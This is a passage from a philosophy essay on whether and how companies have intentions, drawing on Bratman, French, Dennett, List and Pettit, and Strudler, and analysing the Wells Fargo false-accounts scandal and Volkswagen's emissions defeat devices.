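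A board vote is the most obvious way for Acme to acquire a commitment. But subordinates prepare the proposals, and a board of environmentalists may approve a dirty process because somebody lower down discarded the clean one. A commitment can also form without anybody deciding on it. In the example, a competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and there is a public outcry. Some employees become more careful, without meaning to change the company's policy or even noticing that their own habits have changed. Colleagues tolerate or encourage this until being careful is the norm.

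The staff of the fictional Acme gradually change their practices for the better, whereas NASA's engineers gradually came to accept damaged O-rings over successive flights, with bad results. In both cases, an observer who looked only for official decisions to change the rules would miss most of what happened.

Björnsson and Hess, however, would probably disagree with the acceptance test's verdict on the bribe. They allow that a commitment can be the company's own even if it arose from a misunderstanding, or from a member who abused the system for his own ends. They compare such a commitment to a belief formed by wishful thinking, which is irrational but still the person's own. Their criterion is whether the commitment is in a position to govern what the company does. The June order was in that position, since people paid for the valves and made room for them.

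The two verdicts are compatible if they concern different things. In June the manufacturer had a plan to take delivery of certain valves, and did so. It did not select those valves over a competitor's, because nobody compared them by the standards that the company accepts. The plan is enough for a supplier who wants to know whether the company means to pay, but a competitor who complains that the company favours crooked firms needs to show more than the plan.

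### Bratman's kernel and penumbra

Michael Bratman's *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) gives a more exact account of what accepting a rule involves, starting with small groups. If two people paint a house together, each intends that the two of them paint it, and each plans around the other's part. They can share a policy in the same way, such as going for walks together. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Institutions* points out, this is hard to believe of a large company, because an employee can hardly intend the actions of thousands of colleagues he has never heard of.

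Bratman therefore requires only some of the people to share the policy. These people are the *kernel* of the rule, and each intends that the group keep to it. Others, in the *penumbra*, comply for reasons that the kernel gives them, such as pay or the threat of punishment. At the manufacturer, the kernel of the rule about valves might be the engineer, the head of purchasing and the accounts manager. A storeroom clerk who shelves whatever arrives because he is paid to is in the penumbra.

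This covers both foremen from the discussion of Chester Barnard. One thinks the head of operations has a right to close the furnaces, and the other obeys because he has a mortgage. The first could be in the kernel and the second in the penumbra of the same rule. The closure is still the company's decision despite the second man's indifference.

Only people who accept a policy can be accused of inconsistency when they go against it. Suppose the accounts manager blocks an order because she dislikes the salesman. Her colleagues can say that she is going against a policy she shares, without having to show that the policy is good. Roth (2023), in *Shared and Institutional Agency*, a review of Bratman's book, notes that for Bratman an accepted rule may even be morally bankrupt. If the storeroom clerk, who doesn't share the policy, refuses to shelve the valves, his colleagues can't call him inconsistent,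 but they can remind him that he may lose his job. Roth wonders why Bratman needs shared intention at all, if so much of what an institution does depends on people with reasons like the clerk's.

Suppose everyone in an office stays until seven, frowns at anybody who leaves at five, and tells newcomers that "we stay until seven here". Each of them privately thinks this pointless and keeps it up only because the others seem to believe in it. Bratman's account doesn't cover this office, because it needs a kernel of people who share the policy, but the office still seems to have the rule. A defender of the acceptance view should probably say that people accept a rule when they hold one another to it, whatever they privately think, which is closer to Hess's view than to Bratman's.

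### From accepted rules to a company's intentions

According to Bratman, a company needs *rules of procedure* to make decisions, not just a collection of accepted rules. Rules of procedure are accepted ways of settling a question, and some give particular people authority. They connect departments whose members may never meet. In a drug company, for example, one procedure selects penicillin as a product and another settles how to advertise it. The second must take account of the first so that the company advertises something it makes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman sees an institution as a rich web of such rules, which are consistent with one another and interlock.

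Bratman says that an institution intends an action when a procedure of this kind comes out in favour of it, because the result works as an intention does in a person's life. Once the manufacturer has settled on certain valves, people arrange the money and delivery and avoid plans that would conflict with the purchase. Bratman's earlier chapter *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* makes clear that the members need not share a matching intention, so the clerk doesn't have to want the valves.

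The company doesn't need a reason of its own either. *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) discusses Bratman's example of a medical supply company that intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, some want to keep promises to donors, and others think the law requires it. Bratman sees no need for the company itself to choose among these reasons.

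Bratman's view that a company can have intentions without having reasons of its own would suit the bottle maker, whose directors voted to close a plant because of arithmetic, trust and a favour owed. But French argued that a company acts for its own reasons, and used this to explain how it can be answerable for what it does. Brown objects to Bratman's view because praise and blame depend on reasons. If two companies adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers, only the first deserves praise for helping the environment. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, a review essay on the book, suggests a way to accommodate this objection: if companies really can act for no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so.

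Bratman does allow a procedure to specify a purpose. The supply company might decide to send the supplies *in order to* relieve suffering, and people must then adjust what they do if suffering isn't falling. The manufacturer's rule about valves is similar, because it includes the grounds on which the engineer should choose. In cases like these the company can have reasons after all, provided people accept the stated purpose as well as the decision.

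### What French said about unwritten policy

French moved some way toward this position. As Björnsson and Hess read his 1984 book, a company acquires a commitment only through formally designated procedures, so the engineer's five years of placing orders without authorization would not commit the company. French later adopted Bratman's planning account of intention, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Bratman developed it as a theory of individual planning, decades before his book on institutions.

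According to the formula French used in 1996, which Strudler quotes, an employee's act is an intentional act of the company when it implements the company's policy and accords with its procedural rules, because it then serves "to advance corporate plans". The formula leaves open whether unwritten policy and rules are enough. French's older idea of policy as a company's basic belief fits unwritten policy well, since people can share a belief without writing it down. But in 1996 he also wanted companies to have a compliance system and an active ethics officer connected to the decision structure, both of which managers set up officially. The view that accepted rules are enough, written or not, is better seen as a repair to his theory than as something he clearly held.

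### Rules that people follow and deny

The manufacturer's staff might tell an auditor that the head of purchasing always compares three offers. That doesn't matter to the test as long as they keep treating the engineer's choice as decisive among themselves. Similarly, if the salespeople at an export firm bribe customs officers, teach newcomers how to do it, and scold anyone who delays a shipment by refusing, the firm has a rule that requires bribes, whatever its code of conduct contains. Conversely, the smoking ban at the gypsum plant Gouldner studied was a rule for the insurers that people inside ignored.

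A false purpose is harder to detect than a false rule. Brown imagines an oil company that decides to disturb a river delta less "in order to safeguard birdlife", when it really wants to win over customers and investors who care about the environment. Checking whether the birds benefit would not expose the real purpose, because if investors are checking too, the company has a financial reason to make sure the birds benefit.

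Sooner or later, though, people at the company will probably have to argue about the policy. Suppose a biologist proposes an expensive measure that would save many birds but that no investor would ever hear about. Her managers accept the stated purpose if they treat saving the birds as a good reason to spend the money, but not if they ask her what the point would be. The acceptance test can therefore distinguish a company's official purpose from the one its members accept, but only where someone has raised such a question or where we can be confident about how people would have answered it.

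People can also deceive themselves. Suppose a firm's managers almost never hire anyone over fifty, though each believes he picks the best candidate. Nobody gives age as a reason, and nobody would criticize a manager for hiring a woman of fifty-five. By the acceptance test, the firm has no rule against hiring older people, only a bad habit. The firm may still be treating applicants unjustly, since injustice doesn't have to be intentional, but the applicants could reasonably feel that calling it a habit is too lenient.

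### Rules that conflict

If Gulf Oil has one policy of increasing profits and another of obeying competition law, the acceptance test helps settle which should count. Suppose a manager points out that joining the cartel would be illegal. If his colleagues tell him not to be naive, the policy of obeying the law isn't in force, at least when a lot of money is at stake. If they are embarrassed and start looking for a lawyer, the policy probably is in force.

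But suppose Gulf's policy of obeying the law is in force, and its directors knowingly break it. Most people would say that Gulf joined the cartel and broke its own rule. The engineer also broke an accepted rule, yet his choice supposedly did not count as the company's. Anyone who relies on acceptance has to explain why the two cases differ.

The rules that members accept seem to be of two kinds. Some govern what the company should do, and people who discover a breach of one will say "we broke the law". Others are recognition rules, in French's sense, and govern whose choice counts as the company's and on what grounds. The engineer's bribe breached a rule of this second kind, and when his colleagues find out, they will say that he cheated them. Which kind a rule is depends on how the members see a breach of it. This is somewhat circular, because the company's decisions turn out to be the ones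 its people would recognize as its decisions, but many social facts are like this. A team's captain, for example, is whoever the team treats as captain. The circularity causes trouble only when the members disagree about which kind of rule somebody has broken.

Thiokol's recommendation to launch Challenger is a case of this sort. Under the accepted rule, Kilminster's signature committed the company, and he signed. But Boisjoly complained that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that night. If the rule about proof only governed how managers ought to decide, the recommendation was still Thiokol's, though a bad one. To deny that it was Thiokol's, one would have to treat the usual burden of proof as a condition of the company having decided at all, and nobody involved seems to have done that.

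Departments can also accept conflicting rules. If the engineer insists on durable valves and the finance department on cheap ones, they may both accept that the plant manager decides. Bratman's rules of procedure are meant for conflicts like this. But finance and engineering may each believe that the decision is theirs, and the company may end up with the durable valves because the engineer got to the accounts department first. Since the choice didn't follow a procedure that both sides accept, the acceptance view implies that the company never decided, even though it has paid for the valves and fitted them. Real companies are seldom as consistent as Bratman's web, so this must happen fairly often. Anyone who holds the acceptance view will have to give up some ordinary statements about what companies intend.

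### Rules accepted in one department

The Bank Wiring men's limit on output meets every part of the acceptance test, but it was never Western Electric's rule. So a rule doesn't become a company's just because some of the company's people accept it.

Bratman's rules of procedure help here, because no procedure accepted outside the room gave the men a right to set output. The engineer's position is different because the sales staff, the accounts department and the head of purchasing all treat his choice as settling what the company will buy.

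It is not so clear how widely a rule must be accepted. A large company would have hardly any rules if every department had to accept them, but if one department were enough, Western Electric would have had a rule against meeting its own target. A reasonable middle course is to look at the people who have to act on the decision or live with it in their work. That means a handful of people for a choice of valves, but it could mean several thousand for a plant closure, most of them borderline cases.

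Even then, a rule may hold in one place and not in another. The group chief let the wiremen and soldermen trade jobs, so the ban on trading was not in force in that room, though it could have been in the rest of the works. There may be no single answer to whether Western Electric really allowed job trading.

### Wrongdoing that everyone tolerates

Tolerating something is weaker than requiring it. Suppose the staff of a firm round up their taxi fares when they claim expenses. Nobody objects, and nobody minds the one colleague who claims the exact amount. The rule in force permits padding, but it would be odd to say the firm intends its staff to overclaim. Björnsson and Hess point out that behaviour becomes more entrenched the longer people tolerate it. Once the others start calling the honest colleague a troublemaker because his claims make theirs look bad, they have come to require padding.

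However, silence is poor evidence of acceptance. Nobody objected at the end of the Challenger teleconference, although two engineers had just argued against the launch. People who say nothing about wrongdoing may fear losing their jobs. An observer would need to know how they talk about it when it is safe to do so, and whether they would welcome an order to stop.

When people do accept a corrupt rule, the acceptance view has an advantage over French's reliance on official materials because, under it, the export firm can't disown its bribes by producing a code of conduct.

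The view works less well when the company is the victim. In a purchasing department where everyone takes money from suppliers, the accepted rule is to cheat the employer. If the directors don't know and would stop it, the rule belongs to the department, not the company, like the Bank Wiring men's limit. But if the directors take a share as well, nobody inside the company accepts a rule against the payments, and the view implies, absurdly, that the company has decided to be robbed. To say that these people are robbing it, one has to appeal to something they don't accept, such as shareholders' rights or the law.

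## The reply that intentions are read from the organization's conduct

If everyone in a company takes bribes from suppliers, the company will pay too much for what it buys. But it may still chase late payers, haggle over wages and move its warehouse to save rent. People who do business with it would predict its behaviour quite well by assuming that it wants to save money and that its buyers take bribes. They have no reason to think it has decided to be robbed, because that would not explain the haggling.

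Some philosophers think that any organization has whatever intentions best explain and predict its conduct. Its chart, procedures and accepted rules may be good evidence of an intention, or may help produce the conduct, but they don't define the intention. If that is right, Danley's argument is much weaker, because a company can have intentions even if no version of its decision structure specifies them.

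### Predicting a company as if it had a mind

The view owes most to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone playing a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but she can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a sensible player would do. If she leaves her queen undefended, she should expect to lose it. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. He holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict it in this way, so he includes the chess computer, which Danley thought absurd. A stone doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what people can already predict from gravity.

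Deborah Tollefsen applied the idea to groups. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she argues that something is an intentional agent if and only if it is interpretable, and that organizations are interpretable. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she defends the view that certain groups are literally intentional agents. She rejects both the idea that talk of group intentions is metaphor and attempts to analyse it in terms of the members' intentions.

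Tollefsen also requires an agent to have a "rational point of view", a locus of authority and responsibility from which it deliberates. This seems to rule out the chess computer, but it also makes some of the organization's structure relevant again, because a company can deliberate only if some people's deliberation counts as the company's. To find the locus of authority at the manufacturer, an observer would have to ask why everybody goes to the engineer.

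A sceptic might say that the predictions work but the company's mind is a useful fiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, one reason philosophers resist this is that holding organizations responsible, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, seems to presuppose that they literally have intentions. But that practice could rest on a mistake. Dennett's followers have a better answer. They say a person's intentions are also just what makes the best sense of her conduct, so a company's intentions are no more fictional than hers. This answer depends on Dennett's view of people, which many philosophers don't accept.

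Lawmakers have long relied on something like the intentional stance. *Seeing the elephant* explains that legal efforts to control companies mostly treated them as rational profit-maximizers, so a large enough fine should deter them from breaking the law. But the managers responsible may hardly feel the fine. If they keep breaking the law for that reason, we would have predicted the company's conduct better by thinking about the managers than by thinking about the company.

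### What a group needs in order to be an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit give more exact conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has states that represent how things are, states that set how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on its representations to bring about what it wants. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* illustrates this with an imaginary robot that rolls around a table and stands up any bottle that has fallen over. These conditions don't require consciousness or an organization chart. They also seem to fit Acme, Björnsson and Hess's imaginary chemical company. Björnsson and Hess would expect Acme to weaken its commitment to the environment if the greener version of a new product turned out to be wildly expensive.

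An engineer can design a robot to hold one view about each bottle, but a group starts with the views of several people, which can be hard to combine. Suppose three managers at the bottle maker agree that they should replace a furnace if, and only if, it is failing and repairing it would cost more than buying a new one.

| | Is the furnace failing? | Would repair cost more? | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
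| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for replacing the furnace and still refuses to replace it. List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are linked like this, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

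The managers could avoid the problem by voting only on the first two questions and letting the results settle the third. They would then replace the furnace, although only Ann thinks they should. They could also vote on all three, notice the conflict and reconsider. Either way, they need a procedure, so List and Pettit's theory still relies on procedures to explain how a group can behave like an agent. But these procedures needn't be official. They matter because they keep the group's views consistent, which an unwritten habit of sorting out contradictions over lunch could also do.

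Procedures also give people reasons to lie. If the managers vote only on the first two questions, Ben can block the replacement by claiming that the furnace is fine. The group's official view will then be that the furnace isn't failing, though two of the three managers think it is. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that incentives like Ben's can lead groups to form false beliefs, and that treating them as agents then doesn't help us explain or predict what they do.

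An agent with false beliefs can still be predictable. But anyone who took the managers' vote at face value would expect the company to run the furnace hard all winter, while Ann and Ben may be quietly ordering spare parts. Someone who reads intentions from conduct can reply that the company believes whatever it acts on, so if it orders the parts, it believes the furnace is failing. This seems right, but then the company's belief is no longer the one its procedure produced.

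### Patterns that nobody planned

A company's conduct often follows a pattern that nobody chose. Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". He called a strategy *deliberate* if people intended the pattern beforehand, and *emergent* if it came about without or despite their intentions. He thought that almost all strategies were at least partly emergent. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) place eight types of strategy on a continuum between the two. In an "umbrella" strategy, for example, leaders set targets or limits and let other people decide how to work within them.

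The intentions missing from an emergent strategy, as Mintzberg defines it, are those of the people in charge. If conduct reveals a company's intentions, the company might still intend the strategy, even though none of those people had it in mind.

Suppose the manufacturer's engineer enjoys visiting suppliers, and after ten years all of them are within an hour's drive. If one closes and he replaces it with a firm 300 miles away without considering the distance, the company had only a habit of buying locally. But suppose the production staff have come to rely on same-day deliveries, and the company now turns down cheaper suppliers because they are too far away. Then it is natural to say that the company intends to buy locally, even if nobody has ever proposed this as a policy. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives an organization's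 activity. Buying locally would become one of those intentions once the company started making other decisions in order to keep doing it.

### Goals and side effects

The bottle maker produces bottles and smoke, and an observer could predict either with confidence. If Michael Keeley is right that we can't identify an organization's goals without referring to what individuals intended, conduct alone can't show which is the goal and which is a side effect. We call the bottles the goal because we know what the owners and staff are trying to make.

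One reply is that perhaps an organization intends a result if it pursues that result by other means when blocked. If a furnace breaks down, the company runs the others longer or buys bottles from a rival to fill its orders. But if a new filter stops the smoke, the company doesn't look for another way to make it. An observer can check this without asking anybody what they want.

This test works well for goals but can miss the means to them. A company that sends a lorry across a bridge intends it to cross the bridge. If the bridge closes, the lorry takes another road, and nobody looks for another way across the bridge. A company can therefore do something deliberately and still fail the test.

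The test can also attribute employees' persistence to the company. Suppose a firm stops its staff from padding their taxi fares, and they start padding their hotel bills. The staff are pursuing the extra money by other means, but the firm isn't. To see this, an observer has to notice who adjusts to the obstacle and what they get out of it, which is close to asking what they intend. Keeley could fairly say that the test relies on individuals' intentions after all.

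### Sales targets and false accounts at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a good test of these ideas because thousands of its employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) gives the figures that became public in September 2016, when the bank had to pay $185 million in penalties for 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards. The figure for bank accounts is uncertain because the regulator's order said only that they "may not have been authorized".

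The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), in which the bank's independent directors reported what their lawyers learned from 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The directors had overseen the company themselves, and Bloxham's *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) criticized them for passing over the board's own role. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's retail arm, declined to be interviewed. Her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*. But in 2020 the bank admitted to broadly similar facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, part of a $3 billion settlement.

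The bank's 2012 statement of values included the sentence "We start with what the customer needs". The bank had trained staff in sales ethics since 2002, and it dismissed people for opening accounts without consent.

Meanwhile the Community Bank raised its sales goals nearly every year until about 2013. Managers called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. The bank ranked its branches by sales, and in some areas senior managers phoned several times a day to check on progress. In early 2012 an employee who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. But when investigators asked employees why they had cheated, the employees mentioned the pressure to meet their goals much more often than the bonuses.

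Some employees forged signatures. Others moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as if the customer had put it there, because new accounts had to contain money before they counted as sales. The directors' consultants measured how the problem grew and then shrank:

| | Early figure | Worst figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct in a quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 |
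| Resulting dismissals and resignations in a quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 |
| Share of new accounts with more than a trivial deposit | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% |

The bank had more employees by 2013, but even per employee, the number of allegations nearly tripled.

Managers responded mainly by dismissing people. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them at the branches. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was pleased that only about 1% of the Community Bank's staff lost their jobs this way each year, because he took it to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals, found it "mind boggling" that a similar figure was so low, and neither man seems to have considered that the figures covered only the people the bank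 had caught.

The bank could have ended the goals earlier. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that employees felt they couldn't meet them without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or ending them. The bank set up task forces, gave more training and improved its monitoring, but didn't abolish the goals until October 2016. It also paused its active search for offenders for a time in late 2013 and early 2014, apparently because two senior executives were alarmed by the number of dismissals and wanted to find out what was causing the misconduct, so the pause may be less suspicious than it looks.

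### What Wells Fargo intended

The reason to say that the bank intended the false accounts is that its managers knew what was causing them. According to the Department of Justice, the Community Bank's leaders knew that misconduct was widespread and that the sales goals were its root cause. In 2012 Raphaelson told the bank's chief risk officer that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating".

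But the bottle maker also knows that its furnaces produce smoke. When Wells Fargo tightened its checks after 2013, the number of suspect accounts fell steadily, and there is no sign that its leaders looked for another way to produce them. So false accounts don't seem to have been one of the bank's goals.

The false accounts could still have been a means to a goal. Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many products it had sold per household, and false accounts raised that number. But its independent directors reported that removing all the suspect and empty accounts and the suspect credit cards would have lowered the number, then about six, by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The Department of Justice calls the inflation substantial, but its measure includes genuine products that customers never used. The Community Bank's leaders knew that as many as a tenth of the products in the figure had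 gone unused for a year. They considered publishing a more accurate figure but decided against it, partly because investors might have asked about past sales practices. This is good evidence that they wanted to hide the problem, but weaker evidence that they had counted on fraud. The name "50/50 plans" suggests that they expected many regions simply to fall short.

The employees, by contrast, were persistent. When the bank began to require deposits, they faked them, and when it surveyed customers, some employees entered false phone numbers so that nobody could reach the customers. It makes more sense to say that the employees were deceiving the bank to get credit for sales than to treat all of this as the bank's conduct, which would mean that the bank was ingeniously evading its own controls to create false accounts. But we can hardly say that the employees were doing this without mentioning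 what they wanted. Some branch managers were also involved, so the acceptance test would probably give different results for different branches.

There is much less doubt that the bank intended the sales. Many regional leaders blamed worthless accounts on its annual Jump into January campaign, which set higher daily targets. In 2013 the bank replaced this with a campaign that lasted until March, but some witnesses thought little had changed except the name. Regional leaders also asked the Community Bank to stop rewarding staff for selling customers second checking accounts, but it was still doing so when the sales goals ended in 2016.

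The Community Bank's leaders also seem to have tolerated some fraud for the sake of sales. In 2012 a member of Raphaelson's team wrote to him and Tolstedt about "slippage", meaning products that customers didn't want or use. He noted that some of it was dishonest, but warned that strict enforcement risked a "severe decrease in attempts". The Department of Justice found that until about 2015 the leaders saw poor sales quality and integrity as a "necessary byproduct" of higher sales. In the department's press release, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, an official said the settlement held the bank accountable for "tolerating fraudulent conduct".

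The best reading of the Community Bank's conduct is that it intended the sales and tolerated the fraud. This reading also fits how the bank treated its staff, since a company that wanted the sales, and wanted to keep the fraud at a tolerable level, would dismiss the people it caught and keep the goals. Having only tolerated the fraud isn't much of a defence, and some criminal statutes explicitly allow a court to find a company at fault because its culture tolerated an offence.

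It is harder to say this of Wells Fargo as a whole. A bank that had decided how much fraud to put up with would presumably have kept count. But Wells Fargo's human resources staff made no coordinated effort to track the problem, its lawyers mostly handled cases one at a time, and its auditors checked whether the controls caught offenders without asking why there were so many. In May 2015 a committee of the board asked how many people the Community Bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. The presentation it received mentioned 230 and left out the much higher total. The directors did not learn until the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016 that about 5,300 people had been dismissed since 2011.

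Wells Fargo as a whole intended the sales, since Stumpf championed them, the bank boasted of them to investors, and branches across the country worked towards them every day. It is more plausible that the bank had no single intention about the fraud, only departments with their own routines and an executive who kept bad news to herself. The Community Bank kept its goals because its leaders put up with cheating, and adding that Wells Fargo put up with it too doesn't improve the explanation.

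## Whether the intention belongs to the company or to a group inside it

As at Wells Fargo, a working structure may unite only part of a company, such as a few managers, a department or a work group. The intention might then belong to that group and not to the company.

Strudler thinks this is the usual situation when a large company appears to do wrong. He is willing to grant that groups can have intentions but denies that the group in question is the company. His main example is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with *defeat devices*, software that recognized an official emissions test and kept the exhaust within the legal limits only during the test.

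### The pirates and the crew

Strudler imagines three pirates who seize a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck and notice nothing. Strudler thinks it is clear that only the pirates turned the ship. The crew didn't take part in the decision, authorize it or unwittingly help to carry it out. If the crew still count as part of the agent that turned the ship, he sees no principled reason to leave out the prisoners in the brig or the parrots.

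He admits that a company isn't a slave ship, but he thinks most Volkswagen employees were in a similar position. They installed windshields, cleaned floors or served food for pay. Nobody consulted them about important decisions, and the people behind the emissions scheme hid it from them.

One could say instead that the company just is its management. Strudler answers that blaming a company such as Volkswagen would then add nothing to blaming its managers. So a defender of company intentions needs something that connects ordinary employees to the people in charge.

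Pettit thinks employees are tied to the company because they commit themselves to living up to what its spokespersons say. Strudler doubts that they make this commitment. An electrician at Volkswagen accepts an order to work on some wiring, but she has no reason to promise anything about which cars the company makes, and no authority over that to hand to anyone else. Staying in the job isn't a commitment either, even when everybody knows about the company's wrongdoing. Someone at an arms manufacturer may protest publicly against its exports and keep working there because she needs the money. Perhaps she ought to quit, but Strudler doesn't think she authorizes the exports by staying.

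Michael Bratman requires less of people in the penumbra, who need only comply for reasons that come from the kernel. But outsiders also do this. Gustav, the tree-trimmer turned contractor, needs security's permission to enter the grounds and has to see a finance clerk about his pay. Bratman would exclude him because members cooperate with a network of company rules. Strudler replies that a worker who installs seats on the assembly line has hardly more to do with that network than Gustav.

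A marketing manager, by contrast, negotiates her budget, deals with the compliance staff and helps decide what the company will do. Strudler concludes that Bratman's account picks out managers and the people they enlist. It may also pick out several such groups in one company, such as an accounting group and a research group, none of which is the company.

German law gives workers some say in how companies are run, which might make Volkswagen's employees less like the crew. Strudler leaves open how much say they had. But whatever say they had could hardly have connected them to the scheme, because they couldn't approve or reject software they had never heard of.

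### What Volkswagen admitted

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted as true the statement of facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where selling diesels was an important strategic goal. The supervisors in charge realized they couldn't build an engine that met the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough customers, so they had engineers create a defeat device. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

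In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues that software of this kind, which Audi had developed, could "absolutely not be used" in its existing form for the American project. That autumn several engineers raised objections with the head of engine development, who decided at a meeting in November to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In October 2007, after another contentious meeting, the next head also let the project proceed.

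These facts mostly support Strudler. The statement describes six supervisors who took part and refers to an unspecified number of other employees. About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted files as the scheme came to light, though some may have had no earlier part in it. Nothing suggests that assembly workers knew. There also seems to have been more than one group. Audi, which Volkswagen almost entirely owned, designed a separate defeat device for larger engines. The device reduced the cars' use of a cleaning fluid, so the fluid tank could be smaller and leave more room in the trunk.

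Most people at Volkswagen had no part in the scheme, but employees of a Berlin engineering firm, half owned by Volkswagen, helped to create the software. The firm was apparently IAV, whose *Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice concerns a conspiracy charge in the same court case.

Strudler describes the engineers as acting under "corporate management," but all six supervisors ranked below Volkswagen's Management Board, even the one who eventually had about 10,000 people under him. The statement doesn't settle whether anyone on the board knew. According to the Systemic Justice Project's *Lie of Emission*, Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that the device "was not a corporate decision" and pointed to the lack of a board meeting. If the lack of a meeting were enough to show this, a company could avoid intending anything shameful by keeping it off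 the board's agenda.

### Members who take no part

Perhaps a company can intend something without all its members taking part. When a woman decides to move house, we attribute the intention to her, not only to her brain, even though her kidneys don't share it. Collins argues in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* that members are material parts of an organization, as wheels and an engine are parts of a motorcycle, but that sometimes only a few of them are implicated in its wrongdoing. On this view, the windshield installer is part of Volkswagen and Volkswagen committed fraud, but it doesn't follow that he did anything wrong.

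Collins also has a reason for counting people as parts of the company. In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), she points out that philosophers often compare organizations to complicated robots, yet we don't blame robots. She thinks that blame requires a kind of moral self-awareness, which organizations can have because human beings are parts of them.

Strudler could reply that kidneys have no will of their own, so nobody needs to ask whether they have joined in. The comparison with a person also overlooks that part of the woman can move without her doing anything, as when a muscle in her leg twitches. A fraud in one department could be like that twitch or like her decision to move house.

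Another reply is that members needn't endorse what they help to carry out. Collins imagines a government employee who secretly campaigns against a coal mine on weekends but does her part in permitting it during the week. We can't fully explain what she does at work without mentioning her government's decision. *Five elements of group agency* (2025) likewise requires only that members acquiesce intentionally, "if not always" voluntarily. This condition is much easier to meet than Pettit's commitment, but enslaved rowers who obey the pirates seem to meet it too. That may be less absurd than it sounds, because if the pirates attacked a port, its inhabitants might well say that the ship had attacked them, without supposing that the rowers wanted to.

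Unlike the government employee, who knows about the mine, the windshield installer didn't know about the software. Donald Davidson's point about descriptions, on which Peter French relied, is useful here. Volkswagen's factory and sales staff knowingly helped the company sell diesel cars in America, with whatever software the engine developers supplied, but they didn't knowingly help it cheat. So Volkswagen can be the agent of the whole event, including the cheating, because it intended the event under the description "selling diesels". It might still be like Jo, who meant to empty a cup but not to pour away a colleague's coffee. To say that Volkswagen intended to cheat, we have to treat the purposes of the people who knew about the software as the company's own.

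Strudler doesn't dwell on it, but his argument also applies to Volkswagen's decision to sell diesels in America, in which most employees had no part either. If their lack of involvement shows that Volkswagen didn't intend the fraud, it equally shows that Volkswagen didn't intend to enter the American diesel market, even though it did so openly. Strudler might accept this, since he regards talk of a company's wrongdoing as shorthand for what certain people in it did. But anyone who finds it obvious that Volkswagen meant to sell diesels in America has a reason to reject his requirement that a company's members take part in what it does.

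### Posts and resources

The supervisors' purposes might count as Volkswagen's because of the posts they held. Collins says that an act is the organization's when members perform it within the constraints of their roles and because of those roles. Otherwise it may only be the act of private individuals who abuse the organization's procedures. The engineers took their objections to the head of engine development because of that person's post, and the head's answer settled the matter for the same reason. Outsiders with the same skills could have written the software, but they couldn't have put it into about 585,000 cars or certified the cars in Volkswagen's name.

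But control of resources isn't enough to make an intention the company's, since the manufacturer's engineer also used his position when he took the bribe. Presumably no job description at Volkswagen allowed fraud. If a role's constraints are the ones in official documents, companies can't commit crimes, which was John Danley's complaint. If they are the ones that colleagues and superiors enforce, the head of engine development stayed within them, at least within his department. Collins's view favors the second reading, because she counts an organization's informal culture as part of its decision procedure.

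This makes the official structure somewhat relevant again, because the chart explains why the objections went to one person and why the engineers gave way. But the chart mattered only because people treated that person's word as final, and custom can have the same effect, as it did for the manufacturer's engineer. The chart also can't show whether people would accept the head's word on a plan to deceive regulators.

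Strudler needs a test of this kind himself. He wants to stop prosecuting companies, but he would still let company money pay for crimes that managers commit within their roles. To apply that principle, somebody has to distinguish those crimes from a manager's private frauds.

The fact that different people held the same post also weakens his claim that blaming the company is redundant. The statement of facts mentions four people who headed engine development for the Volkswagen brand at different times between 2005 and 2015, and all four took part in the deception. Blaming the head who approved the device in 2006 doesn't explain why new cars still had it nine years later. One supervisor who worked in the department until December 2012 might have kept the scheme going, but it continued after he left. In April 2013 a later head approved a new feature that detected tests by checking whether anyone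 was turning the steering wheel.

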